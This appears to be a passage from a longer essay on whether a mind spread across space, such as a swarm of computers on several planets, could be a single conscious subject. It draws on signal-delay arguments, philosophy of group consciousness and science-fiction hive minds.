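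*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Nelson, uses "conscious subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that belong together, such as the warmth and the taste of one sip of tea. For a distributed mind, the question is whether an experience on Earth and one on Mars could belong to the same bundle. Two recent preprints imply that they could not if the two places are too far apart to interact within one conscious moment.

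### An argument for a size limit

Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A conscious moment takes a finite time, θ, during which the system brings together what it sees, feels and thinks.
2. At some instant within that time, all the ingredients of the moment must be physically present together. It isn't enough for each to occur at some point.
3. During the moment, the sites that hold the ingredients must influence one another in both directions, so each linked pair needs time for a signal and a reply.
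4. Signals travel no faster than some speed v.
5. The greatest distance between two of the sites, D, therefore has a limit:

D ≤ κvθ

The number κ (kappa) depends on which sites have to exchange signals directly. Since a signal and its reply must fit into θ, two linked sites can be at most vθ/2 apart. If every site has to exchange signals with every other, the whole system can be at most vθ/2 across, so κ is ½. If the sites exchange signals only with a central hub, two of them can be on opposite sides of it and up to vθ apart, so κ is 1. With a moment of 20 milliseconds and signals travelling at 10 metres a second, the limit is 10 centimetres without a hub and 20 centimetres, about the size of a human brain, with one.

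The formula follows from the finite moment, the two-way exchange and the speed limit. Bennett's proof doesn't use step 2, the single shared instant, so rejecting that step doesn't remove the size limit. Rejecting two-way exchange does remove it.

Relays make the limit much weaker, because κ is half the number of links between the two sites that are the most links apart, and that number can be as large as we like. In a line of 101 sites that exchange signals only with their neighbours, the ends are 100 links apart, so κ is 50. The line can be 50 times as long as a system with a hub, although a signal may need 50 moments to travel from one end to the other. To get a firm limit, Bennett would have to require that even the most distant sites complete an exchange within one moment, which brings κ back to ½.

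Sendall (2025), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, reaches a similar limit by assuming, as several leading theories of consciousness seem to, that the parts of a unified mind must be able to influence one another within an "integration window". In the human cortex, this window lasts about 100 to 500 milliseconds, in which time light travels 30,000 to 150,000 kilometres. If a reply must also arrive within the window, as one version of Sendall's condition requires, the limit is half that distance. The paper's conclusion mistakenly puts the boundary at billions of kilometres. Sendall's formal definition also allows relays, so it has the same gap as Bennett's.

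Sendall is mainly interested in black holes. Signals can fall through a black hole's horizon but can't come back out, so a mind with parts on both sides loses two-way exchange between them. Sendall concludes that if each side still works well enough alone, one subject becomes two without damage to any part. A horizon sweeps past any falling object at the speed of light, however gently the object approaches. It would take a tenth of a second to cross a swarm 30,000 kilometres wide, so the argument applies to large systems. But it would cross a human brain in half a nanosecond, so the paper can't be right that a brain drifting in at walking pace could also split this way.

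Neither preprint has gone through peer review, and both present their results as conditional on their assumptions. Bennett also ran a simulation in which unity broke down at close to the predicted sizes. But the simulation counted a moment as unified only if every required exchange finished in time, so it can't show that consciousness follows this rule. He also used published measurements of the corpus callosum in 15 primates. In four of them, a signal on a fibre of median thickness would take more than 25 milliseconds to cross between the halves of the brain. Any moment that needs a signal to cross on such fibres must last at least as long as the crossing, but this doesn't show that conscious moments need one.

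### How long can a moment last?

The formula also gives the shortest moment possible for a system of a given size, D/(κv). The table assumes that signals travel at the speed of light.

| System | Distance across | Shortest moment with a hub | Shortest moment if all sites exchange directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planet-sized computer | 12,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Earth and Mars at their farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
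| Swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Sun and the nearest star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |

If its conscious moments lasted as long as a human's, a single mind could span a whole planet, which agrees with Sandberg's estimate for human-like thought. Even a signal sent through optical fibre to the opposite side of the Earth and back takes only 0.2 seconds, which fits within the longer of these moments. These arguments therefore don't rule out a single conscious mind in data centres on several continents.

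Faster minds might have to be much smaller. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2015) assumes that information must last long enough for a subject to experience it, perhaps 0.1 seconds for a human and much less for a faster mind. If a mind thinks a million times as fast as a person, and its moments shrink in proportion from the human 100 to 500 milliseconds, its sites can be at most 15 to 75 metres apart if they all exchange signals directly within one moment.

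A slow mind might instead have very long moments. The figure of 100 to 500 milliseconds comes from human brains, and neither preprint derives it from a law of nature. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines long-lived aliens the size of planets whose internal signals take hours. If such aliens behaved much as we do, only more slowly, it would be hard to justify denying that they were conscious just because they were slow.

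A swarm differs from these aliens because its parts are fast. A node that takes one step per picosecond would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps during a 33-minute moment. It could keep some information unchanged in memory throughout, as step 2 of Bennett's argument may require, but most of its thoughts would finish before the moment ended. At best, the swarm would have a slow experience of the little information its nodes kept unchanged, while the nodes might have fast experiences of their own.

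The lack of a shared "now" is a smaller problem. The times that orbiting machines assign to the same event differ by only a fraction of a second, so information that stays in place across them for minutes is present all at once by any machine's clock.

### Reduced links and divided brains

Requiring two-way exchange has some appeal because one-way influence is so common. A television studio affects millions of viewers, but nobody thinks it forms one mind with them. If one-way signals were enough, the conscious subject would most naturally be the node that receives them all. That node might combine delayed signals from the whole swarm into one experience, but the subject would then be in one place, and the distant nodes would be more like its sense organs.

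A defender of large minds could still argue that unity depends on lasting connections and doesn't need a completed exchange in every moment. Neither preprint presents evidence that rules this out.

The nearest thing to a test comes from people who had surgery for severe epilepsy that cut the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. These patients mostly behave like anyone else in daily life. But when an experimenter shows a picture only to the right half of the brain, a patient can say he saw nothing while his left hand picks out the matching object. The information has reached the systems that control the hand but not the ones that control speech.

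Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, who argues that a split-brain patient has two conscious minds in one body. They themselves think the number of minds may not be definite. They also mention the Hogan twins, whose brains overlap. The twins can report each other's sensory experiences but have different personalities.

These split-brain cases suggest that unity depends on links, but they don't test the effect of delay. Surgery removes most of the bandwidth between the halves of the brain, whereas a slow link between planets can eventually deliver everything. The halves also share a body, so one can see or hear what the other makes the body do. That may explain much of the patients' unified behaviour, and nodes on two planets would have no shared body to help them act as one.

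### The argument that a country is conscious

Schwitzgebel's essay offers the best-known case for thinking that separate parts can form a conscious whole. He addresses *materialists*, who think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. His argument starts from what he thinks most materialists already accept:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being needn't be very clever.
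2. Aliens that behaved like people would be conscious even if their bodies were very different.
3. Such aliens could have bodies with gaps in them, or bodies that contain many smaller animals.
4. Gaps and smaller animals therefore don't prevent consciousness.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually consider important, at least to the degree that a rabbit has them.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

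The argument relies mostly on imagined aliens. "Supersquids" have brains spread over a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while exchanging light signals with the rest of the animal. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps each contain, in total, ten million insects instead of neurons. They think ten times as slowly as people, enjoy Shakespeare and hold political office, though no single insect knows who Shakespeare was.

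To compare the United States with a brain, Schwitzgebel estimates how much information its people exchange. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. The country has 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. If 1/300 of what those cells receive comes from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. The estimate is generous, because people ignore most of what they see, but he notes that neurons filter out a lot too. He grants that the amount of information exchanged isn't enough for consciousness, and adds that the country responds to threats, pursues goals and monitors itself, for instance through a census.

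It is easier to find the conclusion absurd than to refute it. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists, or given a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind.

One reply, which David Chalmers suggested without endorsing, is that perhaps a whole is conscious only if its abilities come mainly from the relations between its parts, whereas the country's abilities come mainly from the intelligence of its citizens. Schwitzgebel grants that a mammoth run by two small people in constant conversation might not be conscious as a whole, but he thinks the country is different because hundreds of millions of people exchange vast amounts of information. He adds that some theories of the human mind also attribute most of its abilities to specialised subsystems. A superintelligence with one brilliant node on Earth and another on Mars closely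 resembles the two-person mammoth, so Chalmers's reply applies more strongly to it than to a swarm of simple machines.

Andy Clark holds that consciousness needs fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons, which would rule out both the country and the swarm. Schwitzgebel offers his slow, planet-sized aliens as a counterexample. Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on other minds, just as the meaning of a thermometer reading depends on the people who read it. Schwitzgebel replies that the citizens are parts of the country, while the people who read a thermometer are outside it.

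### Conscious wholes with conscious parts

Others deny that one conscious being can contain another. Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* ties consciousness to how far a system's information forms a whole that can't be split into independent parts. As Schwitzgebel describes it, the theory's "exclusion postulate" says that when one integrated system contains another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. If a citizen's brain integrates more information than the country does, only the citizen is conscious.

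Schwitzgebel objects that a large enough election, with enough questions on the ballot, might integrate more information than a voter's brain does. All the voters would then lose consciousness, possibly because of a single extra ballot, while continuing to talk and act as before. A swarm of highly integrated nodes raises the same problem. With slow links, the swarm would be many subjects. If engineers kept improving the links, at some point all the nodes would stop having experiences and the swarm as a whole would start having them, perhaps with no visible change. That is very strange, but strangeness alone doesn't refute a theory, as Schwitzgebel says about his own conclusion.

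François Kammerer proposed another rule against conscious wholes with conscious parts in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). In his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), Schwitzgebel doubts that this rule excludes all existing groups. He also objects that the rule makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and looks designed to avoid the unwelcome conclusion that the United States is conscious.

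Tegmark adopts the related principle that a conscious system can't consist of nearly independent parts. This principle creates a conflict between making a large swarm efficient and making it conscious as one, because the independence that helps the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems cope with long delays also counts against their forming one subject.

### Neither clearly one mind nor clearly many

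*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a system that may have no definite number of minds. A computer orbits a planet and stays in constant contact with 200 robots on the ground. If the computer does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sound, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and the computer only passes on messages, there are 200. If they all think and exchange only messages that carry little information, there are 201.

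Between these extremes, signals can be fast and rich enough that it becomes unclear where one mind stops. Suppose 16 robots judge a field of flowers to be 50% blue and four judge it to be 70% blue. The computer might settle on 50%, or on a weighted average of 54%, and send that judgment back to the robots, some of which might then revise their own. If the computer plans to pick one flower and a robot plans to pick another, the stronger plan might win, wherever it came from. The computer's checking what a robot believes could be a mind examining itself, a conversation between two minds, or something in between. The same uncertainty affects moral questions, such as whether a robot that destroys itself on the computer's instructions has died or whether the system has lost a limb.

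Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that engineers could add the connections bit by bit, and that it would be surprising if one extra bit always turned 201 minds into one. This counts against the view that there is always a sharp line, even if nobody can find it. Nothing suggests that every way of joining minds involves a sudden jump, like water freezing, or that the jump would come in the right place.

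They assume that signals cross the gaps without meaningful delay. If the computer were ten light-minutes away, each robot would have to choose its flower on its own, and the computer could influence only slower decisions. Delay would make the system more like many minds, at least for quick thoughts and perceptions.

Relays create another unclear case. Node A might be able to complete an exchange with B within one moment, and B with C, while A is too far from C to do so. If unity depended only on such two-way exchange, A's experience would belong with B's and B's with C's, but not A's with C's. *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024) questions the principle that unity must always carry over along such a chain. If the principle holds, each link joins another node to the same subject, so relays can extend one mind over any distance. Otherwise, a long swarm might contain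 overlapping experiences that nobody could sort into separate subjects.

### What the theories allow

Whether a swarm could be one conscious mind depends heavily on which theory of consciousness is right. The table shows what some of the main views imply for a swarm of computers.

| View | What consciousness requires | Could the swarm be one subject? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global workspace theory | Information that a wide range of systems can use | Yes, if the broadcast reaches enough nodes in time |
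| Higher-order theories | A system that represents other mental states | Yes, but a distant monitor would represent old states |
| Daniel Dennett's "fame in the brain" | Influence on many other processes | Yes, to a degree |
| Integrated information theory | More integration than in any system inside or around it | Only if the whole integrates more than its nodes do |
| Bennett's account | Ingredients present together and two-way exchange within a moment | Only within the size limit, and not on present-day computers |
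| Views that require neurons or their equivalent | The causal powers of a brain | Not unless the machines have those powers |

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the first three views allow cases with no definite number of subjects, while the mathematics of integrated information theory always gives a whole number. They also say it is far from settled which theory is correct.

No existing experiment decides between these views for a distributed system, but Bennett proposes some tests. Engineers could keep the same nodes in place, change only which ones have to exchange signals, and check whether the largest unified system grows in proportion to κ. In a brain, researchers could look for times when all the ingredients of a moment occur, but never all at the same instant. If the usual signs of unity still appeared, step 2 of his argument would be wrong, at least for those signs.

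Both tests need something to measure, such as synchronised brain waves or a subject's own report, but the theories disagree about what would show that an experience is unified. An AI's reports would be especially weak evidence, since engineers could train the same swarm to say "I" or "we".

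## Distributed minds in fiction

Many science fiction stories feature distributed minds like Schwitzgebel's supersquids and antheads. The parts may be insects, dogs, soldiers or moons, and some writers have worked out in detail what holds them together and what would separate them. Such a story can serve as a thought experiment if its author sets the physical rules first and then follows their consequences.

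### Links without delay

Many writers avoid the problem of distance by giving distributed minds instant links. In Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937; e-book, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2020), a disembodied narrator explores the universe by telepathy, and whole worlds later use telepathy to join into a mind that spans the galaxy. Because telepathy takes no time, this mind never has to act on outdated information.

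In the novel, contact doesn't always bring agreement. On one planet, the telepathic travellers find several civilisations of intelligent insect swarms at war. They enter important minds on both sides and help each side understand the other. Most then make peace, but two warlike peoples refuse. They give up only after their victims have disarmed and endured long persecution without fighting back.

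Stapledon paid more attention to physics when he described a single swarm. Its insect-like members, none larger than a beetle, communicate by a natural radio and together form one mind. A nest covers about an acre, which a radio signal crosses in 0.3 microseconds, so delay is no problem. But the radio has a limited range, and a colony founded beyond it becomes a new mind. The insects do the farming and factory work without understanding its purpose. The swarm's mind can no more attend to this work than a person can attend to digestion, and it concentrates on invention and exploration. Insects die and others replace them, so the mind can live indefinitely, though its older memories fade.

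Sandberg describes the human brain in similar terms. Fast low-level systems do most of the perceiving and acting, and the conscious mind believes it started actions that began several hundred milliseconds before it was aware of them. He conjectures that a much larger mind with more layers could also feel that it was acting in real time, even though its top layer was very slow.

The Borg of *Star Trek*, which first appeared in 1989, are a collective that captures people, fits them with machinery and links them to itself. Their signals travel through "subspace", much faster than light, so distant ships can act as one. In the 1990 story "The Best of Both Worlds", the heroes use a captured officer's link to send the Borg a command to sleep, and the attacking ship shuts down and explodes. The weakness is realistic, since a shared workspace passes a false entry on to every reader. But a system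 built to tolerate nodes that send false messages would have checked the command with other nodes before acting on it.

### Packs that think by sound

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the limits of the link between minds shape the Tines' way of life. The Tines look like dogs, and one alone is not much cleverer than a dog, but a pack of four to eight is a single person about as intelligent as a human. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* calls them "more gestalt than Hive Mind". The critic John Clute's *Introduction* (2020) describes their communication as hard to distinguish from telepathy, but it works by sound. Vinge recalls on the Tor/Forge Blog that he had planned to give them a natural radio sense until an early reader suggested ultrasound, which is absorbed by a few metres of air.

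A pack whose members wander too far apart stops being a person because the signal between them becomes too weak. The delay is still short at that distance. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so it crosses a pack five metres wide in about 15 milliseconds. A pack would have to be about 8.5 metres wide to match the 25-millisecond delay that Ringo's group estimated between the halves of a human brain.

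Later in the novel, some Tines wear radio sets that carry their thoughts, which lets one pack spread out far beyond the reach of sound. This is consistent with physics, since radio waves travel almost a million times as fast as sound. A pack could be about 7,500 kilometres wide before a signal took 25 milliseconds to cross it. However, its members would then see and hear completely different surroundings, and the pack would have to combine what they perceived.

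Packs also have trouble when they get too close to one another, because each hears the others' thoughts as well as its own. Dive into Worldbuilding (2013) discusses a scene in which two packs cross a field full of wounded Tines and fragments of broken packs. The danger is more mental than physical, and Vinge calls the mob "mind-numbing". Stapledon similarly described minds made of flocks of birds, which have to protect themselves from neighbours that might disrupt their thoughts as one radio station interferes with another.

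Computers can avoid this problem by labelling each message with its sender, encrypting it and ignoring messages from other minds, so two distributed minds could share a building without mixing. The Tines can't do this because they all broadcast into the same air. The story shows that the boundary of a mind can depend on which signals its parts accept as well as on how far the signals travel.

Vinge also limits the size of a pack. Packs of more than seven are often slow-witted, and the Tines regard packs of more than ten as mindless mobs. He gives no calculation, but a shared channel could cause such a limit. A pack of four has 6 pairs of members, while a pack of eleven has 55. If every pair has to communicate and the air can carry only a fixed amount of information, each pair in the larger pack can exchange about a ninth as much. A swarm of machines can avoid this by using many separate channels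 or by having most pairs communicate only through other members.

The Tines also raise a question of identity, because a pack can replace members that die and so live much longer than any of them. According to Kara.Reviews' *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the ruler Woodcarver has a 500-year-old soul that is now failing. Her enemy Flenser survives only as two of his original members in a new pack. In that pack, the "soul" of another character, Tyrathect, hates everything he stands for and fights him for control.

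Flenser's case resembles two branches of a mind that merge after acquiring different goals. In Critch's theory, such parties could agree in advance how much weight to give each one's goals. Flenser and Tyrathect never made an agreement, so neither has a reason to accept the other's influence. The comparison with a superintelligence is weaker when a pack breaks up, because a lone Tine loses most of its intelligence, while a node cut off from a superintelligence might still be smarter than any human.

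### A ship and a ruler in many bodies

Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) has two distributed minds. One is the *Justice of Toren*, a warship whose artificial intelligence controls thousands of human bodies, called ancillaries. The other is Anaander Mianaai, the ruler of the Radch empire, who lives in thousands of cloned bodies.

The ruler and the ship differ in how they came to have many bodies. In the sequel, *Ancillary Sword* (Leckie, chapter 2), the ruler's clones grow up with implants that join their brains, and in 3,000 years she has never been anyone else. The ship's bodies belonged to prisoners. An implant destroys the prisoner's identity and replaces it with the ship's, and the body may suffer terror and nausea for a week or more while it adjusts. If it doesn't adjust, the ship destroys it and thaws another.

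In one scene, the signals between the twenty bodies of a unit called One Esk suddenly fail, and each body has to act alone. Later the ship is destroyed and only one body survives, under the name Breq. According to WYSU's review (2013), Breq is autonomous, which is so rare that nobody suspects what she is. She can think, remember and pursue a plan for years. In this respect she is a better model of a node than a lone Tine.

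According to the study guide SuperSummary, Breq's separate identity began to form before the ship was destroyed. The ruler had altered the ship's memory, and Breq later recalled her surprise at hearing one of the ship's bodies recite a false account of events. Breq also sees signs that One Esk had been developing its own personality for centuries. Differences in information and experience had therefore already begun the separation, and the break in the link completed it.

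The ruler's bodies disagree about goals. Some support reforms and a treaty with the alien Presger, and others secretly oppose them. The opening of *Ancillary Sword*, which Worlds Without End reproduces, mentions a recent "violent dispute between rival parts" of her. She divides even though her bodies are genetically identical and grew up linked. This is consistent with the earlier argument that copies that start out the same can reach different conclusions when they have different information.

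The ruler can keep a conspiracy secret only if she can hide some memories from parts of herself. Otherwise, every body could read every other body's memory and would learn of the conspiracy as soon as the signals arrived. A designer who wanted to prevent such a split could ban private memory, but sharing every memory would use a great deal of bandwidth, and long delays would still give distant nodes time to act before the others found out. In the sequel, ships travelling through "gate space" can't contact anyone, so a body of the ruler on board couldn't check a decision with the others.

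The sequel also separates shared information from shared identity. Breq now commands a ship with a human crew, and the ship's AI shows her what they are doing in several rooms at once and how they feel. She knows when a young lieutenant is sleeping badly and when a doctor is angry with her. But the crew members remain separate people with their own aims, and one can be angry with Breq because they don't share her reasons.

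### Clouds, moons and slow gods

In *The Black Cloud* (1957), the astronomer Fred Hoyle imagined a single mind spread through a cloud of gas roughly as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The cloud arrives in the Solar System, and scientists discover that it thinks using radio signals. It is surprised to find thinking beings on a planet, where gravity limits the size of their brains.

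Hoyle's scientists debate whether the cloud contains one mind or many. One of them argues that radio carries so much more information than speech that the cloud's parts could share nearly all their thoughts, so it would make little sense to call them individuals. Hippke later made a similar conjecture about digital minds. But even with high bandwidth, a signal would take about eight minutes to cross the cloud. If the thinking parts are that far apart, they can share all their memories from more than eight minutes ago and still have different thoughts now. The cloud is never divided in the plot, but the delay could make it many separate minds when it has to decide quickly.

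Sandberg opens two sections of his paper on giant computers with quotations from David Zindell's novel *Neverness* (1988), in which a godlike being called the Entity has a brain made of moons. Each moon-brain is both "an island of consciousness" and part of the whole, and can divide into trillions of smaller units when it needs to. The quotations do not explain what links the moons.

The organisation would make sense if signals travelled at light speed. A signal would cross a body the size of our Moon in 12 milliseconds, well within the 100 to 500 milliseconds that Sendall gives for a human conscious moment. Between two moons as far apart as the Earth and our Moon, it would take 1.3 seconds. Each moon could therefore be one mind thinking at human speed, but the pair would have to think more slowly to share such moments.

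The online project Orion's Arm, whose contributors write about a shared far future, states the problem of delay most directly. In the project's *Slow Gods and Fast Gods*, Tony Jones and Steve Bowers explain that the speed of light limits how fast a computer built around a star can think, because messages must pass between all its parts until they agree. "Fast gods" get round this with wormholes, shortcuts through space. "Slow gods" do without them, some because they don't want anything so dangerous inside their brains, some to save energy and some on philosophical grounds. A slow god may be just as intelligent as a fast god, but it takes longer to think, so it leaves urgent matters to quick local minds, which can also be highly intelligent.

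Jones and Bowers also describe two ways a slow god can grow, both of which make it slower. It can build computers round other stars and wait years for signals, or add more computers round its own star and give each one less energy. The second option resembles Sandberg's large, cool machine.

These stories overstate how long agreement takes, because a decision doesn't always need every part of the mind. In a swarm spread evenly over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a signal reaches half the nodes in about 12 minutes and all of them in 17. A node can therefore collect a majority's votes in about 24 minutes, compared with 33 for a unanimous vote.

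The project's largest mind is the galaxy brain. Kazlev (2001) writes in *Galaxy Brain* that, without wormholes, its internal delays would be tens of thousands of years, so its top level would be very slow, though its parts could be much faster. If a signal takes 50,000 years each way and a decision needs ten round trips, as in the earlier timetable for a swarm, a joint decision by the whole galaxy takes a million years.

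### Worlds that sleep in step

In *Lockstep* (2014), Karl Schroeder solves the problem of distance for people with ordinary bodies. Thousands of small worlds lie between the stars, and journeys between them take years. Their inhabitants all follow the same schedule, hibernating for thirty years and then waking for a month. A traveller who leaves at the end of one waking month can arrive before the next begins, so the trip seems to everyone to take a single night. The hero wakes after 14,000 years and finds his brother and sister still alive, because only about 40 waking years have passed for them.

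The same arrangement would hide signal delay. If a world sends a question on the last day of a waking month to a world up to 30 light-years away, the message arrives during the sleep. The recipient answers on the first day of the next waking month, and the answer is waiting when the first world wakes again. The exchange takes one month of waking time, whether the other world is one light-year away or 29.

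Digital minds could instead run continuously at about 1/360 of normal speed. The 8.4-year round trip to the nearest star would then feel like eight and a half days, compared with a month if they slept in step. For a partner 25 light-years away, the round trip would feel like 51 days, so sleeping in step would be quicker. The two methods are equally fast at about 15 light-years. Running slowly also gives a node some chance to notice a local emergency, whereas a sleeping world needs machines to keep watch.

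Sleeping in step also causes political problems. One family in the novel controls the hibernation equipment and so has great power over everyone who depends on it. A world that adopts a different calendar loses touch with its neighbours, which makes it hard for any world to leave the system on its own. People outside the system live at full speed, and their civilisations can rise and fall in what the sleepers experience as a few months. Similarly, the compact rivals Takahashi describes can act while a spread-out mind waits for its signals.

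### What the theory supports

The table compares the minds whose authors take distance seriously or give enough detail to calculate a delay. The delays are calculated on the assumption that the pack is five metres wide and the slow god is as far from a Sun-like star as the Earth is from the Sun.

| Mind | Time for a signal to cross it | What keeps it together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge's pack | 15 milliseconds | The members stay close |
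| Hoyle's cloud | 8 minutes | The parts exchange huge amounts of information |
| Slow god | 17 minutes | Local minds handle urgent matters |
| Schroeder's worlds | Months to years | Everybody sleeps while messages travel |
| Galaxy brain | About 100,000 years | The top level decides very rarely |

The theory most strongly supports combining fast local minds with a slow whole. This arrangement follows from the delay ratio, and Curtis and colleagues proposed it for real swarms. Its appearance in several stories adds little support, because the writers and the theorists have influenced one another. Sandberg quotes Zindell, and the entry on galaxy brains adapts a glossary by Sandberg.

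Schroeder's arrangement also works in theory, if all the nodes can wait and keep accurate clocks. Leckie's divided ruler has less support, because nobody has observed a large artificial mind long enough to learn how often its goals would split.

Fiction is least reliable on how to defeat a swarm. In the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), the Borg have a queen, and the drones around her die when she does. The insect-like aliens in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985) also depend on their queens. A careless designer could build a system that depends on one leader in this way, but replicas and leases would let other nodes take over. Even honeybees can usually raise a new queen from a young larva. A whole swarm could more plausibly fail through a fault that all its nodes share, such as the Borg's readiness to obey a false command.

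Stories also tend to assume that linking minds gives them a common will. In one war in *Star Maker*, supporters of a world-mind bombard their opponents with radio signals that either destroy their minds or absorb them. The Borg likewise rebuild everyone they capture. In both cases the link gives one side control over the other's brain, which ordinary communication does not. But if nodes accept changes to their own parameters, as copies do when they train one model together, a message can alter the recipient's skills and perhaps its goals. A designer should therefore treat a channel that carries such changes with much more caution than one that carries only facts.

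### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned against treating such stories as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that people discussing AI often bring up films like *The Terminator* as if they had actually happened. An author chooses one outcome and fills in vivid details, but can't attach probabilities to them. Readers who then try to predict the future start from that outcome, and may not move far enough from it even if they reject it.

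Writers also choose outcomes that make good stories. A queen gives the hero somebody to confront, and a ruler at war with herself makes for more drama than a stable federation. If most fictional swarms collapse, that reflects the needs of plots and can't be used to estimate how often real ones would.

A story can suggest a hypothesis without being evidence for it. Vinge found that replacing radio with ultrasound had many consequences for how packs would live. A theorist can similarly change one property of the link in a model and work out what follows. Fiction also forces an author to decide practical matters that a model may leave out, such as who controls the calendar or whether a mind can hide a memory from itself.

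Researchers could test some of these ideas with today's AI agents. To test Vinge's limit on pack size, they could give groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents the same task, first with one shared channel of fixed capacity and then with separate channels. If larger groups did worse only on the shared channel, crowding on that channel would be the likely cause. To test Leckie's idea, they could alter the record that some copies of a model receive, let all the copies work together, and measure how soon they notice the difference and whether they still cooperate.
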